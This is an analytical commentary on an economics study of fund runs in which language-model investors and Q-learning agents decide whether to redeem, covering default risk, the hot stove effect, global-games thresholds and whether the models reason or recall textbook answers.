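The paper concludes that LLM investors make redemptions hard to predict, but this applies more to individual investors than to the total. If each call is an independent draw, in which the model redeems with, say, 50% probability at a given fundamental, no one can predict what a particular investor will do. But in a fund with 30 active investors, the share redeeming would usually fall within about nine percentage points of 50%, and in a fund with thousands it would hardly vary. That is easier to plan for than a fund where either everyone leaves or nobody does. The harder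 problem for a fund manager would be that the 50% itself could change with a new model or a differently worded prompt.

In the draft, OpenAI's o3-mini switched almost as sharply as the Q-learning investors when selling assets was cheap, so the split does not hold for all language models in all conditions.

### Reasoning or recall

Bank runs are a standard topic in economics, so a language model's training data will include a great deal about them. Anand and colleagues argue that the LLM investors were not simply retrieving a known solution, because then they would all have given the same one. They conclude that the models were behaving strategically and were not "stochastic parrots", a term from Bender and others (2021) for systems that stitch together likely-sounding text without understanding it.

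The disagreement rules out one kind of recall, in which the model repeats a single memorised answer to this game. But for the intermediate range, the textbooks contain two equilibria and several ideas for choosing between them, including efficient focal points, worst-case reasoning, even odds and risk dominance. A model that recalled different ideas on different calls would produce the observed mixture of answers. The ECB article comes close to this explanation when it attributes the noisy answers to the lack of a unique prediction in the economic theory the models use.

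The calculations are better evidence against pure recall. The critical number of redemptions depends on the size of the fund, R, λ and θ, and a model is unlikely to have seen this particular combination worked out. Getting it right for one value of θ after another takes some computation. The model probably computes the payoffs and recalls the principle for choosing between the equilibria, which is roughly what a trained economist would do.

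### Two other ways of asking

The authors tested whether the wording of the prompt had tipped off the model by trying two alternatives, both without default risk.

The context-free prompt doesn't mention a fund. It describes participants who choose between Action A and Action B, with the same payoffs as before. The LLM investors still failed to coordinate in the intermediate range, but they were less likely to choose the action equivalent to redeeming than with the original prompt. More of them expected the others to settle on the efficient outcome.

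The narrative prompt describes the same fund without equations. Each investor has put $100,000 into the fund and can take a guaranteed sum today or wait three months. The prompt explains that the fund sells assets at a discount and gives the value of the assets it must sell to raise $50,000 in cash, which is $62,500 when λ is 0.25. The model has to work out the payoffs from this description. Redemptions showed no clear change from the original prompt, which suggests that the model did not depend on having the formula written out.

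The context-free prompt is only a partial test for recall. It hides the story but keeps the formula and the symbols λ, θ and R, so a model trained on the literature could still recognise the game.

Anand and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback explains why the context-free prompt led to fewer redemptions. This stage of training makes a model more likely to give answers people rate highly, and they cite research in which it also made language models more averse to risk. Mentioning money might trigger that caution and make the model more likely to choose the certain payment, while an abstract game might not.

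This fits poorly with the authors' other findings. They report in their slides that risk aversion played no role in the LLM investors' reasoning once the fund could default, and that the models behaved as if they were risk-neutral without being told to. A generally risk-averse model should have redeemed more in that version, where staying could pay nothing. The conjecture could hold only if the financial wording makes the model wary of what other investors might do but leaves it indifferent to the chance of default.

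A simpler explanation is that the wording may change what the model expects of the others without changing its attitude to risk. In the texts a model learns from, stories about investors redeeming from a fund are often about runs, while descriptions of abstract games with two equilibria often include a remark that one is better for everybody. This explanation would fit the greater number of optimistic beliefs. Describing the abstract game with dollar payoffs, or the fund with points instead of money, would help separate the two explanations.

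### Whether the written reasoning shows what drove the decision

All of this evidence about beliefs comes from text the models wrote, but a language model's choices can depend on things its stated views do not reflect. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, found a clear case in an investment experiment. The models chose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either made or lost $10. The stock was either good, with a 75% chance of a gain, or bad, with a 25% chance, and the models had to learn which from its results.

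Before each choice, Zheng showed the model a picture, asked what memories it brought to mind, and said the picture had nothing to do with the investment. The models chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after cheerful pictures than after gloomy ones. Yet their estimates of the probability that the stock was good hardly changed and stayed close to the correct value. The gap in choices remained when Zheng told the models to base their choices on their own estimates. Asking the models for their beliefs would therefore have missed part of what drove their choices.

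Zheng collected the models' beliefs as numbers, separately from their choices, whereas Anand and colleagues extracted beliefs from the reasoning that came before the decision. Zheng's result therefore suggests caution about stated beliefs in general but does not directly test chains of thought. The effect was also weaker in the more advanced models, OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

The design of the fund experiment is another reason to treat the model's written reasoning as a plausible guide to why one copy redeemed while another stayed. The 30 investors at a given fundamental received the same prompt, and the calls differed only in rounding errors and the text the model then wrote. The rounding errors almost certainly had to change the reasoning before they could change the decision from "stay" to "redeem".

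It is a much weaker guide to influences that all 30 copies share. The context-free prompt changed how many investors expected the efficient outcome, but an investor who reads about a fund writes down its pessimistic expectation and a reason for it, without saying that the word "redeem" made it pessimistic. Only comparing prompts can reveal such an influence.

Researchers could also test the reasoning directly by taking an explanation that ends in "redeem", replacing the sentence in which the investor commits to its belief with an optimistic one, and letting the model continue from there. If the decision changed, that would be evidence that the stated belief influences it. Any group with enough computing power could run this experiment on its own machines, because anyone can download R1.

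## Second experiment: a fund that can default

In the second experiment, Anand and colleagues let the fund default with probability 1 − θ, which leaves nothing for the investors who stayed. Average payoffs don't change, so risk-neutral investors should behave as they did in the first experiment.

The LLM investors nearly did. The Q-learning investors had switched from redeeming to staying at a fundamental of about 0.558 when the fund could not default. With default possible, they kept redeeming up to about 0.85.

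That is well above the no-redemption bound of 0.76. At θ = 0.80, staying pays at least 1.05 on average whatever the others do, but the Q-learning investors redeemed for 1 instead. Their leaving also hurt the 20 passive investors. Once all 30 active investors have left, 12.5 remains for 20 shares, and a passive investor's average payoff falls from 1.60 to 1.00.

Fragility rises as a result. A clean switch at 0.85 would give a fragility of about 0.7, because 14 of the 20 tested fundamentals above 0.5 lie at or below 0.85. This compares with 0.1 in the fund without default risk. A full run throughout the intermediate range would give 0.5.

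In the draft, Anand and colleagues report that the actual switch was gradual. Only some of the investors redeemed at fundamentals between 0.8 and 0.9, and the share fell as the fundamental rose. Redemptions in this range were still increasing when training ended, and results varied a good deal across the 25 training rounds. Anand and colleagues therefore regard the fragility they measured as a lower bound. They expect that with enough episodes the investors would redeem at every fundamental below 1.

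### Why the language models barely reacted

LLM investors redeemed about as often with default risk as without it. They still disagreed in the intermediate range, and their beliefs about one another were distributed much as before. The OpenAI models in the draft didn't react to default risk either.

To find out how the LLM investors handled the risk, Anand and colleagues looked in their written reasoning for the break-even number of redemptions, the number of others who must leave before staying is worth no more than redeeming. In theory this number is 50(2θ − 1)/(2.5θ − 1), which comes from setting the average payoff from staying equal to 1. The table compares it with the investors' average answer. For contrast, the last column shows the break-even number for a moderately risk-averse investor who values a sum of money by its square root.

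| θ | Break-even number in theory | LLM investors' average | Risk-averse investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 6.7 | 6.7 | Always redeems |
| 0.55 | 13.3 | 13.6 | Always redeems |
| 0.60 | 20.0 | 20.0 | Always redeems |
| 0.65 | 24.0 | 24.0 | Always redeems |
| 0.70 | 26.7 | 26.7 | Always redeems |
| 0.75 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.77 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 19.3 |

The investors' answers match the theory almost perfectly. The paper gives figures for 12 fundamentals, and at 11 of them the answers did not vary. At θ = 0.55, the reported mean and variance match 29 correct answers and one answer of 20. Since 20 is also the number of passive investors, the error may have come from how the number was read from the text rather than from the investor's arithmetic.

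The last column shows that even moderate caution would have been noticeable. An investor with that degree of risk aversion would redeem at any fundamental below about 0.71, even if certain that everyone else would stay. An LLM investor could in principle have calculated the break-even point correctly and still redeemed out of caution, but if many had done so, redemption rates would have been higher.

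Anand and colleagues remark that nobody had prompted the LLM investors to be risk-neutral. This is only partly true, because telling an investor to maximise returns is close to telling it to compare average returns. The prompt also gave the exact probability of default, so an investor averse to unknown odds would have been uncertain only about the other investors. A prompt that described the money as somebody's retirement savings might have led to more cautious decisions.

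### How a few defaults teach an investor to leave

The authors explain the Q-learning investors' behaviour with the hot stove effect. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, took the name from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on even a cold one again. They showed that learning from experience creates a bias against risky and new options, because learners repeat what has worked and drop what hasn't.

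The bias arises because overestimates get corrected but underestimates don't. Someone who thinks too highly of a restaurant goes back, has a few mediocre meals and revises their opinion. Someone who had bad luck on the first visit never returns, so they never find out that the restaurant is good.

In the fund, an investor's estimate for redeeming quickly settles at 1, while its estimate for staying keeps moving, because each payoff is either 2 or 0 when nobody else redeems. At θ = 0.80, five defaults in a row change a correct estimate of 1.6 as follows:

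1.6 → 1.44 → 1.30 → 1.17 → 1.05 → 0.94

After the fifth default, redeeming looks better and the investor leaves. Nothing about the fund has changed, and staying is still worth 1.6 on average. The chance of such a streak is 0.2 to the fifth power, and a stronger fund makes the necessary streak both longer and less likely:

| θ | Correct estimate if all stay | Defaults in a row needed to fall below 1 | Odds of such a streak |
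|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 4 | 1 in 256 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 5 | 1 in 3,125 |
| 0.85 | 1.70 | 6 | 1 in 88,000 |
| 0.90 | 1.80 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.95 | 1.90 | 7 | 1 in 1.3 billion |

Each of the 25 fundamentals comes up about 20,000 times in a training round, so streaks like these are almost certain at 0.80 and unlikely at 0.90. The Q-learning investors' behaviour changes in roughly this range.

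The risk is higher than the table shows, because the defaults need not be consecutive. At θ = 0.85, six defaults with one good payoff somewhere among them also bring the estimate below 1. An investor who keeps staying at 0.85 would see its estimate fall below 1 roughly once in several thousand tries, allowing for all such sequences and for the estimate sometimes being low already when the defaults begin. At 0.90, this would still be rare within one training round.

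Under the paper's long-run prediction, any fundamental below 1 will eventually produce a streak that drives the investor out for good if exploration fades. But given these odds, the wait at θ = 0.95 would be many times longer than the study's half a million episodes, so the prediction may have no practical meaning there.

### Why the mistake lasts

If an investor's estimate for staying has fallen to 0.94, a single payoff of 2 raises it to 1.05, and the investor goes back to staying. But the investor can receive that payoff only by staying, which it now does only when it explores and randomly picks "stay".

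Early in training this happens soon. At episode 100,000 the investor stays by chance about once in every five encounters with that fundamental. By episode 300,000 it does so once in 40, and at the end of training once in 300. Each fundamental comes up about once in 25 episodes, so one try in 300 encounters means a wait of more than 7,000 episodes. Equally bad luck therefore keeps the investor away much longer at the end of training than at the start.

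Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, proved that this kind of learning produces caution even when nobody programs it in and there are no other investors. Their program chooses between a lever that always pays 0 and a lever that pays 1 or −1 with equal odds. It usually picks the lever with the higher average so far, and explores less often over time. Both levers pay 0 on average, but the probability that the program picks the safe one approaches 100%.

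Their proof depends on how long the program spends favoring each lever. While the risky lever looks better, the program pulls it constantly, so its average keeps moving and soon drops below that of the safe lever. After that, the program hardly ever pulls the risky lever, so its average barely moves. The program can therefore change its preference equally often in both directions and still spend nearly all its time favoring the safe lever.

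The setting of this result differs from the fund in two ways. Haupt and Narayanan's program gives all past payoffs equal weight, and their theorem requires exploration to fade slowly enough that the total number of random choices grows without limit. Under these conditions, the program eventually finds a risky option that is truly better, although their simulations show that the bias can last a long time. The Q-learning investors instead give most weight to their latest payoffs, and their random choices would total only about 100,000 even if training never ended.

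The mistake also depends on the Q-learning investors learning only from the action they take. At θ = 0.80 the passive investors get paid in four episodes out of five, but a Q-learning investor that has redeemed learns nothing from this. A real fund publishes its returns, so people who have sold their shares can still see that it is doing well. If the Q-learning investors had updated their estimate for staying after every episode, including those in which they had redeemed, a run of bad luck would usually have kept them out for only a few episodes.

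Evidence on whether people learn to avoid risk after bad outcomes is mixed. *Hot Stove Effect*, an online research summary, makes a similar point about information: friends and bosses lead people to try things they would otherwise have avoided, which breaks the bias. It also describes research by Dittmar and Duchin in which company managers who had earlier worked for a firm that went bankrupt, or suffered another financial shock, later borrowed and invested less. But in two experiments by Biele, Erev and Ert, in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, where the odds changed over time, the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. People were more likely to take a risk after a risky choice that lost than after a safe choice. A Q-learning investor's estimate can only fall after a default, so the simulation may exaggerate how human investors would respond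 to the same experience.

### Why the investors leave together and return slowly

So far the explanation involves one investor. In a group of 30, two further things happen.

When the fund defaults, every investor who stayed in that episode is affected. Late in training, investors who have been staying at θ = 0.80 have all received nearly the same recent payoffs, so their estimates should be almost identical. Five defaults in a row would push nearly all of these estimates below 1 at about the same time, without any investor taking the others' actions into account.

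The investors then make it harder for one another to come back. If a fund has only one investor, one good payoff of 2 is enough to correct the investor's estimate. If the other 29 have left, selling costs have used up part of the fund, and a good payoff is only 1.31. That raises an estimate from 0.94 to 0.98, still below 1, so the investor needs a second success. Even then, the estimate can easily fall back below 1, because staying alone at θ = 0.80 is worth only 1.05 on average. The estimate of an investor who always stayed would be below 1 about a third of the time.

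Investors also return one at a time, because each explores independently. This may explain the partial redemptions in the draft. Between θ = 0.8 and 0.9, Anand and colleagues counted up to about 100,000 episodes per training round in which some investors redeemed while others stayed. In the fund without default risk, they counted about 15,000 at every level of the fundamental.

The published curves average 25 rounds, so they don't show whether investors left suddenly in any single round. The average could rise steadily even if each group left abruptly, as long as the groups left at different times. The large differences between rounds are consistent with this but don't prove it. Plotting a few individual rounds would answer the question.

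### Changing the loss, the learning rate and the queue

Anand and colleagues ran three further experiments on the Q-learning investors and made an argument about a fourth. In the most informative experiment, investors get a fixed amount, Y, in a default, and the payout in good times falls just enough to keep the average payout the same. For example, with Y = 0.75 and θ = 0.80, if nobody redeems, an investor who stays receives about 1.81 in good times or 0.75 in a default, instead of 2 or 0.

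With Y at 0.75, the point at which investors switched from redeeming to staying fell by about 20 percentage points, to around 0.65. They no longer redeemed where staying was best whatever the others did. Since average payoffs were the same, the size of the loss must have mattered. The arithmetic supports this, because at θ = 0.80 it would now take 12 defaults in a row to lower the estimate from 1.6 to below 1, and the chance of that is about 1 in 240 million.

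According to the paper, milder losses only slow the drift, which continues as long as a default pays less than redeeming. If Y were 1 or more, defaults alone could never push the estimate below 1, and the problem would disappear.

The learning-rate experiment uses a single fundamental, θ = 0.80. At every learning rate tested, the investors first learned to stay. At the higher rates, they later drifted back towards redeeming, and the faster they learned, the sooner this happened. The slowest learners were still staying at the end of the simulation.

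Anand and colleagues conclude that slower learning merely postpones the problem. That is true in principle, but the postponement can be enormous:

| Learning rate | Defaults in a row needed at θ = 0.80 | Odds of such a streak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 1 in 125 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1 in 3,125 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 1 in 10 million |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the investor would need 47 defaults in a row. No simulation would run long enough for that to happen, and mixed sequences of good and bad payoffs would not help much. The main result therefore depends heavily on the choice of 0.1. Denrell and March pointed out that slow learning protects a learner from rejecting good options too early but makes it more likely to persist with bad ones. This persistence does little harm in the fund game, because the chance of default at a given fundamental never changes. It could do a lot of harm in a real market,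 where a fund that was safe last year may not be safe now.

This experiment tested whether investors preferred redeeming only because it was the one option with a certain payoff. All investors were active, and the fund could run out of money. If more than 80% of them redeemed, those at the front of the queue got 1 and the rest got nothing. Although this made redeeming risky too, the switch moved up from about 0.85 to 0.95.

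This result is hard to interpret because the change also gives investors better reasons to leave. If everyone else redeems, an investor who stays is certain to get nothing, while one who joins the queue still has about an 80% chance of being paid. A full run is therefore an equilibrium at fundamentals where it wasn't before, and the no-redemption bound no longer exists. Removing the passive investors also makes the fund more fragile, even when nobody is turned away. When half the active investors redeem, those who stay lose about 11% of their payoff to selling costs in the original fund and 25% in the new one. The experiment does show that excessive redemptions can occur without a guaranteed payoff from redeeming. Keeping the original fund but making redemption pay 0 or 2 with equal probability would test how much the guarantee matters.

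The paper does not include an experiment with constant exploration. It acknowledges that constant exploration would make the estimates more accurate, because investors would keep trying the fund after a default, but considers it unrealistic because exploration is costly. In the game, however, the cost is low. An investor that explored 10% of the time would redeem by chance in 5% of episodes. At θ = 0.80, it would lose 0.60 each time, or 0.03 per episode on average, whereas an investor that always redeems loses 0.60 in every episode.

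Constant exploration would not remove the bias completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory of the hot stove effect to learners who choose a disliked option less often instead of dropping it. An investor that explored 10% of the time would still test a low opinion of the fund only once in 20 encounters, but a high opinion nearly every time. Haupt and Narayanan proved that two other changes can restore risk neutrality in their setting, though Anand and colleagues tested neither. The first gives more weight to payoffs from choices the program was unlikely to make. The second adds a bonus to the estimate of a rarely tried option, so that the program eventually tries it again.

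The argument from training costs has another weakness, because expensive training gives a firm the same reason to stop learning as to stop exploring. In the simulation, exploration fades, but each new payoff still changes the estimate by as much as ever. At θ = 0.80, the investors had learned to stay before they drifted away, so they would have kept staying if a firm had frozen their tables at that point. The result is most relevant to systems that keep learning from live results but no longer try actions they believe are worse. Some firms may well want such a system, since markets change and deliberate experiments with clients' money are hard to defend.

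### Is it a run?

The ECB article describes the Q-learning investors as prone to "extreme bank run-like dynamics" and compares the result to a panic. In a panic, people leave because they fear that others will. We can test this comparison by observing what a Q-learning investor does when it is the only investor in the fund.

Anand and colleagues tested this in the draft by putting a single active investor in the fund, so that nobody else could redeem and the fund had no selling costs unless that investor left. With default risk, the investor redeemed at fundamentals well above its usual switching point of 0.5, and it behaved more like the 30 investors together than as it had alone in the safer fund. They concluded that uncertainty about the payoff mattered more than uncertainty about other investors. The published paper includes a lone investor only in the fund without default risk, so it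 omits the clearest evidence that the excessive redemptions do not require a panic.

The comparison in the draft is between curves, with no figures for the difference, so the two causes can't be separated exactly. But the bounds from the theory allow a rough division of the 0.7 fragility:

| Fundamentals at which all redeem | Contribution to fragility | What others' redemptions do |
|---|---|---|
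| 0.5 to 0.558 | 0.1 | The group redeems here even without default risk |
| 0.558 to 0.76 | 0.4 | They make redeeming the right choice once everyone else does it |
| 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.2 | They make staying less attractive, but still better than redeeming |

The outcome in the middle row can reasonably be called a run. Defaults drive the investors out, and once they have all left, no single investor would gain by returning. This is a bad equilibrium, like the one in Diamond and Dybvig's bank model, although the investors reached it through bad luck with defaults rather than fear that others would withdraw.

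Above 0.76, every investor could do better by changing only its own choice, so the ECB article's description of investors trapped in a "lose-lose" equilibrium fits poorly. Anand and colleagues acknowledge in the working paper that "all redeem" is not an equilibrium of the model in part of this range. That outcome is stable only in the sense that the investors have stopped gathering the evidence that would change their behaviour.

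In their slides, Anand and colleagues call the excessive fragility "a rational adaptation", which is also hard to accept. Avoiding an option that has paid badly can be rational if you have little other evidence. But an investor at θ = 0.80 may have stayed thousands of times, with an average payoff well above 1, before five defaults make it leave. It leaves because its update rule has discarded nearly all of that experience.

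The timing also differs from that of a bank run, in which depositors abandon a bank they were content with the day before. The Q-learning investors may leave suddenly the first time, but afterwards they redeem almost every time they face the same fundamental, even when the previous payout was good. A real fund in that position would have lost most of its customers permanently, which is a different problem from a sudden shortage of cash.

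Assurances about what others would do would not bring investors back, since the lone investor redeemed even though nobody else could leave. Illiquidity also mattered less than it would in a panic. In the draft, Anand and colleagues found that making the assets harder to sell raised fragility less in the fund that could default than in the one that could not.

A fund with no selling costs (λ = 0) would separate the causes more clearly. In such a fund, 30 Q-learning investors would still experience the same defaults, but their redemptions would no longer affect one another's payoffs. Any redemptions above θ = 0.5 would then come from learned avoidance alone, and the difference from the original result would measure the investors' effect on one another.

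## Third experiment: private signals and hard-to-sell assets

Every investor knew the fundamental exactly in the first two experiments, but in the third each saw only a private signal of it. The signal's error was equally likely to fall anywhere between −η and +η, and Anand and colleagues tried η = 0.01 and η = 0.05. If the true fundamental is 0.55 and η is 0.05, one investor might see 0.51 and another 0.59.

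In theory, even tiny errors in investors' private signals leave only one equilibrium in the intermediate range, where there would otherwise be two.

### How small errors remove an equilibrium

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced this idea in 1993 and called such situations global games. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain it with Carlsson and van Damme's two-player example. Each player decides whether to invest. Not investing pays 0, while investing pays θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not. If both players know θ, both invest when θ is above 1 and neither does when θ is below 0. When θ is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which neither does.

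If each player sees θ with a small error, a player with a signal below 0 won't invest. A player with a signal just above 0 has about a 50% chance of facing someone whose signal is below 0, so investing would pay about −0.5 on average at best. This player won't invest either, which makes investing unattractive at slightly higher signals, and so on upwards. The same argument works downwards from 1, where players always invest. The two arguments meet at 0.5, however small the errors are.

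The fund works the same way. Investors with signals below 0.5 redeem regardless of what the others do. If η is 0.01, an investor with a signal of 0.505 should expect about eight of the 29 others to have signals below 0.5. Even if all the rest stay, those redemptions reduce the average payoff from staying to about 0.95, so this investor redeems too. At the other end, investors with signals above the no-redemption bound of 0.76 always stay, which makes staying the better choice for those just below it.

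Goldstein and Pauzner applied this approach to bank runs in 2005. The single prediction still includes panics, since an investor who redeems at a signal of 0.55 does so only because of what others might do.

### Finding the threshold

An investor whose signal is at the threshold is indifferent between redeeming and staying. To find the threshold, we need to know how many others this investor expects will redeem.

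The marginal investor expects everyone with a lower signal to redeem, but doesn't know how its own signal ranks among the others. All 30 errors come from the same distribution, so its signal is equally likely to have any rank. The number of other investors who redeem is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to 29. Morris and Shin call this kind of belief Laplacian, after Laplace's suggestion that we treat unknown events as equally likely.

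The fraction in the payoff formula, 1 − λW/(N − W), is 1 if nobody else redeems and 0.65 if all 29 do. Its average over the 30 possible numbers is 0.874. Staying therefore pays 2 × θ × 0.874 on average, which equals 1 when

θ* = 1 / (2 × 0.874) = 0.572

This is slightly above the coin-toss threshold of 0.558 from the first experiment. The marginal investor here assigns a one-in-six chance to 25 or more redemptions, which would almost never happen if 29 people tossed separate coins. Runs that large do the most damage to the investors who stay.

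The formula is exact only when the errors are close to zero. With η = 0.05, the marginal investor should also consider that fewer others redeem when the fund is strong, which makes staying slightly better and lowers the threshold to about 0.569.

The theory also predicts what share of investors will redeem at each true fundamental. Within η of the threshold, the share is (θ* − θ + η) / 2η, the probability that a signal falls below θ*. At the tested fundamentals this gives:

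| True fundamental | Share redeeming, η = 0.01 | Share redeeming, η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.525 | 100% | 97% |
| 0.550 | 100% | 72% |
| 0.575 | 34% | 47% |
| 0.600 | 0% | 22% |
| 0.625 | 0% | 0% |

### The LLM investors agree on a method

Anand and colleagues introduced the signals by adding a few lines to the prompt. They told the investor that θ is random, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, and that it does not observe θ directly. They defined the private signal as θ plus an error, gave the value of η, and stated that different investors' signals are independent. They then gave the investor its own signal.

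The LLM investors' redemptions closely followed the theory at both levels of precision. With η = 0.01, the investors switched sharply around the threshold, and with η = 0.05, the share redeeming fell gradually.

Their written reasoning also became much more uniform. At θ = 0.55 and η = 0.05, all 30 investors assumed that the others would redeem if their signals were below some cutoff. Without signals, investors at the same fundamental had held four different beliefs. The new category is more convincing than the earlier ones because the published list of standard beliefs given to the second language model doesn't include a cutoff rule. Unless the list was different in this experiment, that model must have found the rule in the investors' texts.

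In the round shown in the paper, 16 of these 30 investors redeemed and 14 stayed. The authors attribute the split to differences in the signals, because the investors' reasoning was the same. But the formula predicts that 72% will redeem, which is 21 or 22 investors. The chance of 16 or fewer redeeming is about 1 in 40, or about 1 in 20 with the more exact threshold of 0.569.

We can't infer much about the cutoff from one draw of 30 signals. A common cutoff anywhere from about 0.535 to 0.57 could easily have produced this split, and that range includes the coin-toss threshold. A cutoff of 0.6 is impossible, because all 30 signals were below it and everyone would have redeemed. Without the signals, a 16–14 split also can't be distinguished from 30 coin tosses. The evidence for a cutoff therefore comes from the written reasoning and from the match with theory at other fundamentals.

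The data already collected could show whether the investors shared a cutoff. If they did, everyone who redeemed must have had a lower signal than everyone who stayed. The paper doesn't report the individual signals needed to check this.

According to the ECB article, private signals lead the language models "to take the same action". That is roughly true with η = 0.01, but with η = 0.05 the investors still split almost evenly at θ = 0.55. The signals do make withdrawals more predictable. Without them, the LLM investors disagreed across the intermediate range from 0.5 to 0.76. With noisy signals, the theory predicts disagreement only between about 0.52 and 0.62, and someone who knows the fundamental can calculate roughly how many investors will leave.

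### The Q-learning investors redeem too much when signals are noisy

A Q-learning investor treats its signal as the state and looks up the matching row in its table. It has no information that the signal contains an error. Its payoff still depends on the true fundamental, so each Q-value becomes an average over all the fundamentals that could have produced that signal.

With η = 0.01 and no default risk, the Q-learning investors closely followed the theory. With η = 0.05, they redeemed more than the theory predicts, though default risk caused a larger bias. In the draft, Anand and colleagues report that fragility was always lower with noisy signals and no default risk than with default risk and no signals.

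Unlike in the fund that could default, the share of investors redeeming also stabilised, at intermediate values. The paper describes this as a benefit, since small differences in information keep investors from all leaving at once.

Anand and colleagues attribute the bias to disagreement among investors. Investors with low signals redeem, which reduces the payoff to those who stay and lowers their estimates of that payoff. This explains why some redeem and others stay, but it doesn't explain why redemptions exceed the theoretical level. The threshold of 0.572 already accounts for the effect of redemptions by investors with lower signals. If the Q-learning investors had accurate estimates of their average payoffs, they would have no reason to redeem when their signals were above it.

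A more likely cause is error in the estimates. For an investor at the threshold with η = 0.05, staying can pay from about 0.68 to 1.24, depending on the true fundamental and how many others leave, so its running estimate is typically off by 0.03 or 0.04. An estimate that is too low can then set off the hot stove effect even without defaults. With η = 0.01, payoffs vary like this only for signals very close to the threshold, so the effect has few chances to occur. In a fund that can default, the typical error near the threshold is about 0.2, which would explain why the bias is so much larger there. If this explanation is right, repeating the noisy-signal experiment with a lower learning rate should reduce the excess redemptions.

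If this is right, the paper's description of the partial redemptions as an equilibrium outcome needs a qualification. The model has only one equilibrium once signals are private. The Q-learning investors' redemptions are partial, as in that equilibrium, but higher than it predicts.

### Do Q-learning investors respond to signals?

The ECB article calls Q-learning investors "unresponsive" to private signals, but the working paper reports that they are more sensitive to signal precision than the LLM investors are.

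Default risk probably explains the difference. The article's chart notes leave out whether the fund could default. But according to the article, its first chart shows Q-learning investors redeeming even when fundamentals are strong, which happens in the working paper only with default risk. If the chart with private signals also shows a fund that can default, the Q-learning investors were already redeeming at most levels of fundamentals before the signals arrived, so the signals could change little.

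Even then, "unresponsive" is too strong, because in the draft Anand and colleagues found that noisier signals led to noticeably more redemptions in the fund that could default. The article's claim should be that private signals don't stop Q-learning investors from redeeming too much, and can make the problem worse.

### Measuring fragility

The paper compares funds with different levels of illiquidity by their fragility, the average share of investors redeeming over the 20 tested fundamentals above 0.5. This measure counts redemptions but ignores how much each one loses the investor. Compared with everyone staying, an investor who leaves at θ = 0.525 gives up 0.05 and one who leaves at θ = 0.95 gives up 0.90, yet both count equally. Fragility therefore understates the difference between the two kinds of AI. In the second experiment, a clean switch at 0.85 gave the Q-learning investors a fragility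 of 0.7, about six times what the theory predicts for private signals. The active investors' loss would be roughly 20 times the theory's prediction, because so many of the extra redemptions happen in strong funds.

Illiquidity raises fragility in the theory by moving the threshold. The table applies the paper's formulas to four values of λ:

| Illiquidity, λ | Threshold, θ* | No-redemption bound | Predicted fragility, η = 0.01 | Predicted fragility, η = 0.05 |
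|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.513 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 0.15 | 0.541 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.572 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.35 | 0.607 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

As assets become harder to sell, the range in which a run is possible grows much faster than the range in which the theory predicts one. At λ = 0.35, a full run could hurt almost any fund, but the theory predicts that investors redeem only at signals below about 0.61. Signal precision hardly affects predicted fragility, because noise adds some redemptions above the threshold and removes about as many below it.

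### How illiquidity affected each kind of investor

Anand and colleagues show the results as curves, without giving the underlying numbers.

| Investors | η = 0.01 | η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM, no default risk | Close to theory, rising with λ | Close to theory, rising with λ |
| Q-learning, no default risk | Mostly close to theory | Above theory, rising with λ |
| Q-learning, default risk | Very high, almost flat | High, rising with λ |

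The curve is probably flat because making the assets harder to sell could hardly add redemptions. With default risk and precise signals, the Q-learning investors already redeemed at almost every value of the fundamental. Illiquidity still hurts the passive investors, who never leave and pay higher selling costs whenever the others redeem.

The bottom right result seems less secure. In the draft, fragility in the fund that could default barely changed with illiquidity at either level of noise. In the published version, it rises clearly with illiquidity when signals are noisy. The theory and the two noise levels are the same in both versions, but the Q-learning investors explore for longer in the published one. If that explains the change, the effect of illiquidity on these investors depends on a training setting that a regulator could not observe from outside.

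The paper also never combined private signals with default risk for the LLM investors, since default risk had made no difference to them before. But in that earlier test, the prompt gave the exact probability of default. With a private signal, the investor would know that probability only approximately, as investors in real funds do. Many people dislike unknown odds more than known ones, and combining the two conditions would have been the first real test of whether the language model does too.

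### Reasoning or recognition

The LLM investors succeeded with private signals, but as in the first experiment, it is unclear whether they reasoned their way to the answer or recalled it. The lines added to the prompt are almost the standard opening of a global-games paper, with a uniformly distributed θ, a private signal x = θ + ε and independent errors. An economics student who saw them would know which method to use.

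The investors' justifications are direct evidence that some of them recognized the game. The second language model sorted these justifications into three groups, including one for investors who explicitly identified the problem as a global game. The authors write that the investors "seem to recognize the structure of the underlying game".

Recognition alone can't produce the right threshold, though. Calculating it requires averaging over 30 possible numbers of redemptions, and the result depends on λ. The LLM investors' fragility followed the theory as λ rose from 0.05 to 0.35, so they must have adapted the method to each fund, at least approximately, rather than repeating one memorised cutoff.

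The language models also didn't need to follow the long chain of reasoning behind the threshold. Morris and Shin describe a shortcut that leads to the same answer, which is to treat every possible share of redemptions as equally likely. A language model that has read about the shortcut can apply it in one step. Matching the theory is therefore good evidence that the model can choose and carry out a known method, but weak evidence that it would find the method by itself.

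Describing the same signals without the textbook language could separate the effect of the signals from the effect of the wording. The authors suggest combining private signals with their narrative prompt, which describes the fund in everyday terms, but they have not tried it. They expect more varied beliefs if the prompt leaves out how the signals work. The ECB article suggests that private signals could remedy poor coordination among language models, but the remedy may lie in how the signals are described.

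A second test would keep the textbook language but tell the model that all investors receive the same signal with the same error. Each investor would then know what signal the others had received, and "all redeem" and "all stay" would both be equilibria again. A model that reasons from the details should account for this, while one that responds to familiar wording would probably still calculate a cutoff.

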